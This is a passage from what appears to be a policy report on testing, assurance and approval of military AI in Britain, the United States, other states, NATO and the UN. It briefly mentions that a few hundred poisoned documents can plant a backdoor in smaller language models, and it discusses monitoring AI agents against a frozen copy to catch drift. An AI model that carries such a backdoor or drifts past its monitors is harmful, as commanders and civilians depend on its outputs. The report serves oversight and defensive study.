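Testers therefore have to check the whole arrangement, which can take more work than testing the model alone. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook tells them to verify that the monitor recognises unreliable outputs in real time, that the switch happens quickly enough, and that the alternative performs adequately in the cases it receives. The last check matters because those cases may be unusually hard. If the alternative is a person, testers must also look for fatigue, inattention and slow reactions. An analyst who has had nothing to do for three hours may not be ready when the monitor suddenly hands over a case.

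A fallback also has to be safe. A drone can stop giving labels when its confidence in them falls, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a ship's gun that shuts down during a missile attack may lead to the crew's deaths.

### Staged fielding and evidence that expires

Some evidence about a system can come only from using it. In staged fielding, an army starts with a few systems in low-risk conditions and expands their use only if the results are good. The drone might first fly over a training area where patrols check every label, then over quiet roads, and finally over a contested border.

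The 3/*n* rule gives a rough guide to how fast to expand. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the next stage has *g* times as many trials, the army could expect up to *g* × *n* × 3/*n* = 3*g* failures, which is 30 if it expands tenfold and six if it doubles. If each failure could lead to an air strike on civilians, even six is far too many, and the army has to keep patrols or second cameras checking the labels as it expands. The formula also assumes that the next stage is no harder than the last, which is untrue if the army has saved the contested border for the end.

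Test evidence should also expire. Richard and colleagues recommend treating fielding as a continuing decision, with stated conditions under which test results lapse and a named owner for each remaining uncertainty. For the drone, the results might lapse after six months, after any retraining, at the first snowfall, or when the enemy captures a drone intact. The targeting record for the Minab compound had no such limit and remained in place for about a decade after it had become out of date.

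Agents need extra triggers for retesting because they can change without an update. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests. The army would regularly give both versions a sample of the same real inputs and compare what they do. The frozen copy provides a fixed reference, whereas a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour may miss a slow decline. However, a difference between the two versions does not show which one is right, and some difference is expected because agents are given memory so that their behaviour can change. No one has established how much change should require a new test. A threshold set too low would keep the agent under review most of the time, while one set too high would leave the army relying on test results that no longer apply.

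Whoever is responsible for a test's expiry date needs the authority to ground the system. During a campaign, the easiest response to an expired test will be to extend the date by another month, and an officer who refuses will have to explain to a commander why the drones are not flying.

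## What the British and American defence departments require

An officer who grounds a drone because its tests have expired needs the backing of rules and superiors. Britain has put most of its rules for military AI into one directive, which covers both targeting models and a personnel department's chatbot. The United States has a short list of principles for all AI, a demanding directive for autonomous weapons, a separate manual on operational testing, and a 2026 strategy under which officials must treat slow testing as a danger in itself. The fictional surveillance drone would go to senior officials in Britain if its risks were high enough, but in the United States it would not face the most demanding review because it carries no weapon.

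### The documents

The UK Ministry of Defence issued version 1.1 of its directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that plan supplies or suggest courses of action, and language models that handle personnel work. It excludes search engines, predictive text on phones, and office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the results carry little risk. Teams have to follow requirements marked "must" and should normally follow those marked "should". A team that cannot comply may "tailor" the directive by departing from a requirement, then assessing and managing the extra risk. In its cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

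The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. Researchers were still studying the 2024 text in June 2026, and the ministry does not appear to have published a replacement since.

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The list resembles the five British principles, but it has no scale of approvals attached and so does not specify who must authorise what.

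The American defence department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets its policy on human involvement in the use of autonomous weapons. According to Sari (2026), the directive's definition of these weapons, like most, depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. The department requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

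| Question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks do the rules name? | Unpredictability, opacity, bias, tampering | Bias, poor traceability, unintended behaviour (2020); unintended attacks (3000.09); delay, ideological "tuning" (2026) |
| Who owns the risk? | Named risk owners, with a senior officer overseeing AI in each organisation | Commanders and operators in use; programme officials for safety hazards |
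| What evidence do they want? | Tests inside and outside the approved conditions, in proportion to the risk | For autonomous weapons, realistic tests against an adapting enemy; for other AI, it varies |
| Who approves? | One of three levels, up to ministers | For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials, twice |
| What can outsiders see? | The directive and a summary report | Directives, audits, court records, some reports to Congress |

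### The risks each side names

The British ministry addresses all four intrinsic risks, as well as over-reliance. It gives AI's "unpredictable and opaque behaviour" as a reason to ask whether a project needs AI at all. For any component whose risk is major or worse, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get that reasoning agreed. The ministry also tells teams to look for unwanted bias, poisoned training data, inputs crafted to mislead a model, false but credible text from language models, and failures that spread between connected systems. It wants training to help users judge when to trust a system.

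The American principles cover bias, traceability and reliability, but they address tampering only through a general mention of security. Directive 3000.09 goes further by requiring evidence that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures, which would include painting their tanks.

The strategy that the Department of War issued on 9 January 2026 lists different risks, namely falling behind rivals and models with ideological "tuning". It argues that moving too slowly is riskier than deploying models that are imperfectly aligned with their users' intentions. The strategy does not appear to cancel the 2020 principles, and the department's detailed test guidance still covers brittleness and attack. But a programme manager will find it hard to tell from these documents which one takes precedence when a test is late.

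The American rules are also uneven. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a study of the US defence department's route for buying software, found that guidance was strongest on testing and only partial on human oversight. The study treats oversight as one of the factors that can decide whether an AI capability is acceptable at all.

### Who accepts the risk, and who can stop a system

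British project teams rate the risk of each use of AI on a five-level scale, based on the likelihood and impact of harm. For "minor" and "moderate" risks, the branch concerned, such as the Army, oversees approval and can delegate it. "Major" risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. "Severe" and "critical" risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The level of approval does not depend on a program's cost, so even a cheap one can go to ministers. The ministry's AI policy unit gives special attention to AI used in physical attacks or in novel and contentious ways.

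The level of approval depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards "are in place and working as intended". This is practical, since almost anything connected with weapons would look critical without its safeguards. But it lets a project lower its own approval level by assuming that people will catch the errors. In the earlier calculation for the surveillance drone, wrongful strikes rose fivefold when the analyst caught half the errors instead of nine in ten. A team that assumed nine in ten might get approval from the Army alone, and no one above the Army would learn how much the risk depended on the analyst. A simple fix seems to be requiring teams to measure how often their safeguards work before counting them.

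Each large defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on these officers' first year, lists 17 organisations that have nominated one, including the three armed services, the nuclear weapons maker AWE and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. A RAISO makes sure the organisation has the right processes, training and ways to raise problems. When a system moves from its developers to its users, the receiving RAISO has to understand and accept the risk of using it. RAISOs do not test or certify systems, and the people who run individual projects remain responsible for most risks.

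Each organisation's board must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. This gives a senior official a regular reason to ask questions. But the statement could become a formality, as the Nimrod's safety case did, if nobody ever sends one back.

The ministry requires a safe halt if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, and the halt lasts until the risks are under control. A system that behaves outside its acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level". The directive does not name the person who gives the order to stop. This matters on an operation, because the commander who depends on the drone and the official who rated its risk may disagree.

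In the American system, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide on the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the approval requirement if the military need is urgent, but not the separate legal review.

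The American directive is stricter than the British scheme in one respect, because a favourable risk rating cannot move the decision to a lower office. But it is also much narrower. It excludes unarmed platforms and does not require senior review for software that only recommends targets. The Maven Smart System, which helped choose targets in Iran, therefore needs no such review, although a wrong recommendation can kill as many people as a weapon fired at the wrong target. The British rule, JSP 936, explicitly covers decision-support tools, which seems clearly better.

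American programmes have long used a scale similar to the British one for hazards in general, taken from a safety standard for all military equipment. Under it, a programme manager can accept low and medium safety risks but must refer serious and high ones to a higher authority. It works well enough for a model that mislabels vans if someone has estimated the error rate, but badly if nobody has.

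Britain may also be loosening its position on human control. The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that ministers are re-examining the 2022 policy, which requires human involvement appropriate to the context when a weapon selects and attacks targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there should always be a human in the loop but that commanders needed the ability to remove that human "when required". If ministers adopt this, the British position would come close to the American one, which has never required a human in the loop in every case.

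### Evidence, and "as good as before"

Both departments want tests that match the conditions of use, and new tests after a model changes. The UK Ministry of Defence requires separate data for training, development testing and independent verification. Teams have to show how a system performs throughout its approved conditions, at their limits and outside them. The more people will rely on the system, the more confidence the ministry requires. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to be tested again if learning changes how it operates. The Defense Department's manual for operational tests of AI does not yet cover language models.

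The British ministry's directive gives teams the option of showing that performance is "globally at least equivalent" to that of whatever the AI replaces. This option is attractive because it avoids comparing a model with perfection, but teams also have to consider whether the old standard is still acceptable.

But a system can match the analysts' error rate and still do more harm, because it examines more vehicles. Suppose analysts working by hand examined 200 civilian vehicles a week and mislabelled 5 per cent, or ten. The drone examines 1,000 and mislabels 4 per cent, or forty, so it passes the test on error rates but puts four times as many people in danger. It may also find many more enemy vehicles, and commanders may think that justifies the added danger, but they would then be relying on the drone's benefits rather than on its being as safe as the analysts. Few armies have also measured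 how often their analysts were wrong, and without that figure they cannot check whether a system is "at least as good".

The directive's hardest requirement to meet may be that teams must assure and document the provenance of all data used to train and test AI from outside suppliers. An army could do this for 80,000 photographs of lorries, but not for a commercial language model trained on a large part of the public internet. A few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor in smaller models. A team that wants a commercial language model would have to tailor the directive to remove this requirement. That may be reasonable for a tool that drafts routine letters, but it would exempt the models whose use is spreading fastest.

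The ministry applies the same rules to foreign AI. Before British forces use a model from another country, the RAISO must be satisfied, with a statement of assurance, that it meets British policy. The requirement covers even American software that has passed an American review. It is less clear how a British officer would check a commercial model whose developer keeps its training data secret.

### Putting the British directive into practice

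In October 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence described its work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". In the ministry's report, most organisations said that AI had some place in their strategies, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority were not yet using AI. Several had built the directive into their existing checks. The Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs) wanted dedicated staff, since many relied on experts who helped alongside their main jobs. They also expected more systems to pass from developers to operational units.

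The report's finding that governance matches the level of AI activity is based on statements that the organisations wrote about themselves, and the ministry chose what to publish, which weakens it as evidence. The report contains no count of systems refused, halted or sent back, which would be the most direct sign that the rules have any effect.

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which promotes AI across the British forces, published an AI Practitioner's Handbook. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook covers a system from design to use and indicates how the ministry expects developers to produce evidence and manage risks that change over time. In March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, the centre also opened an AI Model Arena, which tests the performance, reliability, robustness and security of suppliers' models against the directive's requirements.

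With a common test bench, a buyer does not have to rely on each supplier's own figures. However, the bench tests only models, and the directive requires confidence in whole systems, which for a vehicle detector would include the drone and the analyst.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, released in June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow went through the requirements of the JSP 936 directive one by one and grouped the remaining practical problems into eight areas. PulseAugur's summary of the paper, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, mentions managing evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethics. Another area is how to tell when the evidence and the argument built on it are adequate. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a sound foundation for governance but the ministry still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Because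 they interpreted a text and did not follow projects, their study is good evidence of where teams are likely to struggle but cannot show how often they do.

The directive requires teams to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate". *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that contracts do not yet put this rule into concrete terms. For the drone, a contract could require the supplier to help check 100 confirmed labels a week and to retrain the model if the error rate passes 3 per cent. Without such terms, the army may discover the failure and then have to negotiate over who pays to fix it.

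A disclosure in November 2026 suggests that the ministry has trouble seeing how its staff use AI. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the ministry, answering a freedom of information request, said it leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. JSP 936 requires products made with AI to state clearly that AI was used. The lack of central tracking is compatible with this rule, because labelling each document does not require a central register and the directive does not cover low-risk office tools. But without a register, nobody can easily count the labels or, if a model is found to invent sources, find every policy paper that relied on it.

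### The American test office and the push for speed

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The services run most of the trials, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, judges the results and reports to Congress. By law, a major programme cannot go into full production until the office has submitted its report, though the office has no power to forbid a weapon.

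In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. The services kept their own testers, so operational testing continued, but the office had about half as many staff to check whether those tests were demanding enough. AI specialists were already scarce, and AI systems need more of this scrutiny than a new lorry does because a supplier can choose test conditions that resemble the system's training data.

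Under the January 2026 strategy, officials should treat "blockers", including obstacles in testing and certification, as operational risks. The strategy sets up a board that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 and the manual on AI testing are department policy, not statute. The strategy also aims to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of release.

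That target is hard to reconcile with the evidence described earlier. The army with the drone needed about six weeks of confirmed labels to have a good chance of noticing that an error rate had doubled. If its supplier released a new model each month, the army would replace each version before learning whether it was worse. Automated tests are much faster and may be enough for a tool that summarises regulations, but they cannot show how analysts will react to the new model's mistakes.

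Agent Network will show how the department handles this tension. The January strategy described it as a project to use AI agents in battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to executing attacks. The department has published no test standard that covers such agents, so nobody outside the department can hold it to the "rigorous testing" it promised at the launch in June 2026.

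### What outsiders can check

British citizens can read the ministry's summary of its RAISOs' statements, but not the statements themselves. They can also read the directive, except for its references to internal policies and Part 2, the toolkit for rating ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence researchers, states that the toolkit is not currently available to the public. Outsiders therefore know that a "severe" system goes to the Second Permanent Secretary, but not what makes a system severe. The ministry's AI ethics panel, which includes critics from universities and civil society, had met ten times by October 2025. It advises on policies and case studies but does not approve systems.

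Outsiders have more ways to scrutinise the American department, mostly because Congress and the courts require them. The test office reports to Congress every year, congressional auditors publish reviews of weapons programmes, and Congress has required periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Anthropic lawsuit put internal memoranda about a commercial model into the public record. These channels do not guarantee an answer about a particular failure, and Congress's questions about Maven and Minab have gone unanswered.

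A ministry has good reasons to hide how its drone recognises tanks, but much weaker reasons to hide the yearly totals of systems it rated as severe risks, systems it stopped, and accidents it recorded, because an enemy would learn almost nothing from those totals.

### Does delay endanger soldiers?

One argument for speed is that an army without a new system has to rely on what it already uses, which may be worse. If a drone could find ambushes, patrols will keep driving into them while it is being tested. Another argument is that enemies will field their own systems. Carns argued, according to To Vima, that adversaries will not operate under the same limits. Kapusta and colleagues, writing largely from inside the Pentagon's AI office, also hold that the department has to field AI faster than it has in the past.

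The best evidence that delay kills concerns vehicles. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war found in 2016 that the ministry had been slow to respond to roadside bombs, and that the delay in providing better protected patrol vehicles should not have been tolerated. The evidence for AI is thinner. The UK Parliament's Defence Committee says that forces in Ukraine are already using AI effectively. This supports adopting AI, but it does not show that skipping tests saved anyone. Ukrainian units also get results from the front within days, a form of testing that a peacetime army lacks.

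Critics reply that speed moves the risk from the test range to the field, where soldiers and civilians bear it. In 2003, Patriot crews went to war with a fault that training had already revealed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm rose when American forces introduced AI into targeting in Somalia, and it finds no evidence that the technology reduced that harm. This undercuts the claim that AI makes strikes more careful, but it does not prove that AI caused the rise, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, at about the time Maven began.

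Evidence from the war in Iran has the same problem. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, cite reports of nearly 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours. They believe that digital systems made both deliberate and accidental harm possible at that speed. But they add that the systems' part in the toll is hard to separate from the effect of the Pentagon's decision to cut its offices for protecting civilians.

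In Britain, the team building the Digital Targeting Web, which will link British sensors, commanders and weapons, adopted the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". According to the UK Defence Journal, Tollast and colleagues call this a misunderstanding, because a safeguard adds a step and cannot speed up targeting, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object. Some practitioners they interviewed doubted that rigorous safeguards were worth having against enemies who ignore them.

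Tollast and colleagues are right about a single attack but probably wrong about a campaign. In a region where the drone raises 293 alarms, 198 of them false, an analyst needs about ten hours to check each alarm for two minutes. If the checks catch 90 per cent of the false alarms, and each of those would have sent out a patrol for an hour, they save 178 hours of patrols. However, every true report still arrives two minutes later, which could be fatal if a missile is on its way. Armies can also do some of the work before fighting starts by agreeing which sites are protected.

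Clear rules can also save time before a system reaches the field. Kapusta and colleagues blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about testing and assurance, and the UK Ministry of Defence reports that its directive has let teams proceed with greater confidence. The ministry has an interest in saying so, and has published no figures on how long approvals took before and after the directive. Its 2025 report warns that poor assurance can lead the ministry to use systems before they are safe, or too late.

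Whether to test first depends on how likely a serious hidden fault is and how quickly someone would notice it. Suppose analysts working alone send commanders five wrong reports a week, and the new drone would send two if it worked properly. Waiting 20 weeks for tests would then mean 60 wrong reports that a working drone would have prevented. A drone with a hidden fault sends 30 wrong reports a week, 25 more than the analysts. If nobody is monitoring it, the fault lasts the full 20 weeks and causes 500 extra wrong reports, so fielding early makes sense only if the chance of such a fault is below about 11 per cent. If monitors spot the fault in two weeks and the army goes back to its analysts, the fault causes only 50 extra wrong reports, and fielding early makes sense if the chance is below about 55 per cent.

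The figures are invented and count every wrong report as equally harmful, but the pattern should hold more widely. An army that wants to move fast needs more people checking results in the field, with the authority to switch a system off. The American department has sped up and halved its independent test office within a year. Britain has appointed the officers and written a duty to halt systems, but has not yet reported anyone acting on it.

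## What other militaries, NATO and international agreements require

The governments of Singapore, India, Japan and Australia worry about much the same faults in military AI as Britain's does, but their requirements differ a good deal. Some have published only principles, while others require officials to carry out specific reviews. The international agreements on military AI are not binding so far, and they are firmer about human control than about how often a model is wrong.

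### Singapore and India

Singapore's four principles for military AI, announced in 2021, are that systems should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. *Singapore's National Submission on the Topic of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN, links each principle to a risk. "Responsible" addresses unplanned behaviour, so every system needs a well-defined purpose. "Reliable" addresses errors, including unintended bias, and "robust" addresses malicious actors. "Safe" addresses failures where lives are at stake, and covers the people and equipment near a system as well as the system itself.

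Singapore treats unexplainability, or the "black box effect", as a matter of robustness, and its remedy is for developers to document their work. These records would help an accident investigator find out which photographs the drone's model learned from, but would not help an analyst understand why the model labelled a particular van "military". The principles are a statement of policy and include no error rates or named officials. Singapore reports that they have guided its testing and deployment, so there may be stricter rules that outsiders cannot read.

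India's Chief of Defence Staff released a guide for evaluators, the Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework, in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The British, American and Singaporean lists have no separate heading for privacy, although attackers can extract training data from a model.

On 21 October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told the UN committee on disarmament that India had developed this framework. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) reports the speech but mentions no system that the framework has approved or rejected. The speech is a diplomatic statement and places no duty on Indian officers.

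### Japan and Australia

Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for AI in the research and development of defence equipment. Officials first classify a project as high or low risk by how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through two separate reviews. A legal and policy review rules out lethal weapons that work without human involvement, and a technical review covers intrinsic risks, in areas such as reliability and transparency.

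These are ministry guidelines, not a statute, and they cover development rather than use. If the drone's model passed its review and then failed over snow, such a scheme would not automatically require another review. An unarmed drone might also count as low risk, even though its labels can lead to an attack.

Australia began with a guide and later adopted a policy. In 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra to work out how to build military AI ethically. They noticed that existing lists of principles could contradict one another, so *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) offers questions and tools instead. The questions cover responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The tools are a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger projects above a certain level of ethical risk, a legal and ethical assurance plan that the contractor must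 write. The cover page states that the method is not an official position of the defence department.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) binds officials, though as internal policy rather than law. It covers the department, the armed forces and the submarine agency, while the signals intelligence agency follows its own framework. Its most useful provision is the "Accountable Officer", an identifiable official who answers for a system at its current stage. Before handing the system on, this officer must document its risks and limitations, accept them, and communicate them to the next officer. For example, if a drone had not been tested over snow, the officer responsible for buying it would have to tell the officer responsible for its use.

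Two of the policy's principles leave a lot to interpretation. One requires the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs to be "traceable". Hardly any large neural network would meet a strict reading of this, though a log of inputs and outputs might satisfy a loose one. Britain's defence ministry, by contrast, openly accepts some systems whose individual decisions nobody can explain. The other principle requires developers to make bias detectable and correctable where they can reasonably anticipate it. A supplier that had never looked at lorries in the mountains could argue that it had no reason to anticipate a problem there.

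The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) argues that funding for AI has grown faster than its governance, since almost every line of a defence budget that commits about A$425 billion to new capability by 2035–36 now includes money for AI. The article calls for auditable records for high-stakes outputs and for thresholds that slow AI-assisted decisions when a conflict might escalate. It is an opinion piece, but the Australian policy settings do lack anything like Britain's scale of approvals, so it is hard to tell which systems a senior official must review.

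### China

China's official positions are diplomatic statements. In a 2021 paper for the UN weapons talks, it called on states to keep weapons under human control and urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. China also distinguishes acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which have five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention at any point, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

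The fifth feature, unpredictability, is an intrinsic risk. But China seems to require all five features at once, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition however unpredictable it was. A ban on these terms would cover almost no weapons an army would want to buy.

Chinese military writers are franker about the technology. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a Georgetown University study. Many of the writers doubted that commanders could trust systems they could not explain, and worried about attacks on data and networks. They also complained of poor data, which is understandable because China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979.

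The journal articles are decent evidence that fear of unreliable AI is not confined to the West, and this fear gives rival armies at least one common interest. But the articles are not military orders, they predate the current generation of models, and researchers have a reason to emphasise problems they want funding to solve. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fear affects how China tests its systems, because China does not appear to have published any counterpart to the British directive.

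### NATO and an ally's test results

NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Two of them, lawfulness and "responsibility and accountability", concern people's conduct. The other four are explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation, and they mostly concern intrinsic risks. Tampering comes under reliability, which requires testing for security and robustness. The principles are a political commitment, and each member applies them through its own rules.

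NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI and proposed an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and evaluation. In 2025, NATO's operational command bought a version of the Maven Smart System. This made shared testing more pressing, because officers from 32 countries may now rely on software that few of their governments have tested.

Even if both measure honestly, allies can make little use of each other's test results until they agree on what to count. Suppose one ally offers another a drone with a report that its model is wrong 2 per cent of the time. The first ally counted video frames, and each vehicle appears in 20 of them. The second ally counts vehicles, and treats a vehicle as mislabelled if any frame is wrong. If the errors affect the same few vehicles in every frame, 2 per cent of vehicles are mislabelled. If errors occur independently in each frame,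 about 33 per cent are (1 − 0.98²⁰).

Even if allies agree on definitions, one ally's test results may not apply in another's operating conditions. Some allies recognise one another's airworthiness approvals for military aircraft, and this works fairly well because a wing produces lift in the same way over Spain and Norway. But an AI model trained on data from dry Spanish hills may fail in a Norwegian winter. An ally adopting the model would have to repeat at least the tests that depend on terrain, local vehicles and its own analysts' working habits.

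A military that buys an AI model from abroad may not be able to repeat the supplier's tests, because the supplier's country might refuse to hand over the model, and the buyer might refuse to hand over photographs that reveal what its sensors can see. A shared test centre can get around this by running the seller's model on the buyer's photographs and releasing only the results. Both sides have to trust the centre, which is easier between allies.

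Someone must also be held responsible if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Assaad and colleagues say joint development under AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, is difficult partly because assurance standards differ and responsibility is divided across borders. Under their own countries' policies, a British officer has to be satisfied that a foreign model meets British rules, and an Australian officer has to accept its risks, even if the model has an American certificate.

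### Declarations and who endorsed them

The main international texts outside the UN are all voluntary. They are a declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and the outcomes of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña.

| Text | Support | On intrinsic risks | On human control and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration (2023) | More than 50 states, but not China, Russia or India | Bias, auditability, testing, systems that keep learning, an off switch | Legal reviews; senior oversight of high-consequence uses |
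| REAIM *Call to Action* (2023) | More than 50 states, including the US and China | Research and testing before adoption | Human responsibility and oversight |
| REAIM *Blueprint for Action* (2024) | More than 60 states, including the US but not China | Malfunction, bias, explainability | Human involvement, including in nuclear decisions |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action* (2026) | 45 states, without the US or China | Reliability, bias, explainability, poisoned data, emergent behaviour | Accountability, legal reviews, human judgement |

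The political declaration has the most precise passage on unpredictability. States that endorse it should monitor systems that learn or update in use, to make sure critical safety features have not degraded. This would apply to an agent whose memory grows, which is one of the hardest cases to test. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed from November 2023 does not.

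REAIM (2026) covers intrinsic risks more fully than the earlier summit texts. It lists cyber threats, manipulated data and models, and unanticipated behaviour, and calls for testing systems against defined uses, protecting data from poisoning, and keeping audit trails. Other paragraphs cover lawful use, and one says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. However, the text says only that states should "consider" risk assessments and "promote" robust testing, so a government could endorse all of it without testing any systems. Unlike the 2024 text, it does not mention nuclear weapons.

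Support for the summit texts has fallen as they have become more detailed. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed at the time. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Singapore, Japan, Australia and Britain, but not India or eight of NATO's 32 members. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that this was the first of the three texts with neither American nor Chinese support, and doubts whether there will be another summit.

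The American government has turned against international AI agreements in general, so the detail may not be why states declined to sign. The lost signatures also matter less than they seem to, because a government can make a voluntary text binding on its officials by writing it into its own rules. The Australian policy settings, for example, state that they implement the political declaration and the first two REAIM texts.

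### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (resolution 79/239, 2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the risks it names include an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. In the UNIDIR taxonomy, these are dangers to global security, not faults in the technology. The resolution, like others of its kind from the General Assembly, is a recommendation.

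In committee, 165 states voted for the 2024 resolution and only Russia and North Korea voted against. A year later the Assembly adopted a follow-up, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States warned of a path towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

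The Assembly also demanded human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. United Nations records show that Britain and the United States voted against the resolution. Britain had already promised to keep its own nuclear weapons under human political control, so a vote against the resolution does not necessarily mean support for machine control. The resolution also refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers tend to resist.

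Resolution 80/58 led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI in general. Its mandate, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to let states share their views and to produce a factual summary. The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. Russia opposed anything binding, and the participants agreed on little beyond holding further talks. That autumn the UN adopted a resolution on military AI for a third year, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), from South Korea's official website.

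Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In 2019 every party to the talks, including the United States, China and Russia, accepted 11 guiding principles. Most concern law and human responsibility, but two address intrinsic risks by calling for risk assessments during design and testing and for safeguards against hacking and false data. None of the 11 is binding, and they apply only to autonomous weapons.

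The parties have made little progress since. In November 2026 seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a rulebook. The conference instead extended its discussions until 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that global efforts on AI and security grew in breadth and depth during 2025. The events of 2026 suggest that the number of meetings is a poor guide to how much the leading military powers will accept.

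### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than in the larger forums, though much of it is not in writing. In November 2024, both governments publicly stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

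Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that neither side included this agreement in a written statement.

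Even a written version would cover only human control, and a commander who approves a target because the database is ten years out of date has still exercised that control. The incident channel seems more relevant to intrinsic risks, because it could let one side explain quickly that a drone had crossed a border by mistake, though the other side might not believe the explanation.

### Confidence-building measures

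The best-known confidence-building measures between rivals are the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* suggests options for AI that include sharing good practice in testing, publishing how a state conducts legal reviews, holding military-to-military talks, and setting up a database of incidents.

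In May 2024, Puscas asked delegates from a diverse group of states to score such measures from 1 to 4 for acceptability and likely impact. Publicly committing to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7, and scored 3.3 for impact. Sharing good practice in testing scored 3.5 and 3.2. Publishing the steps of a legal review scored only 3.0 for acceptability, and a new UN expert group 2.5. The delegates most favoured the measure that reveals the least, though they were a selected group and the differences are small.

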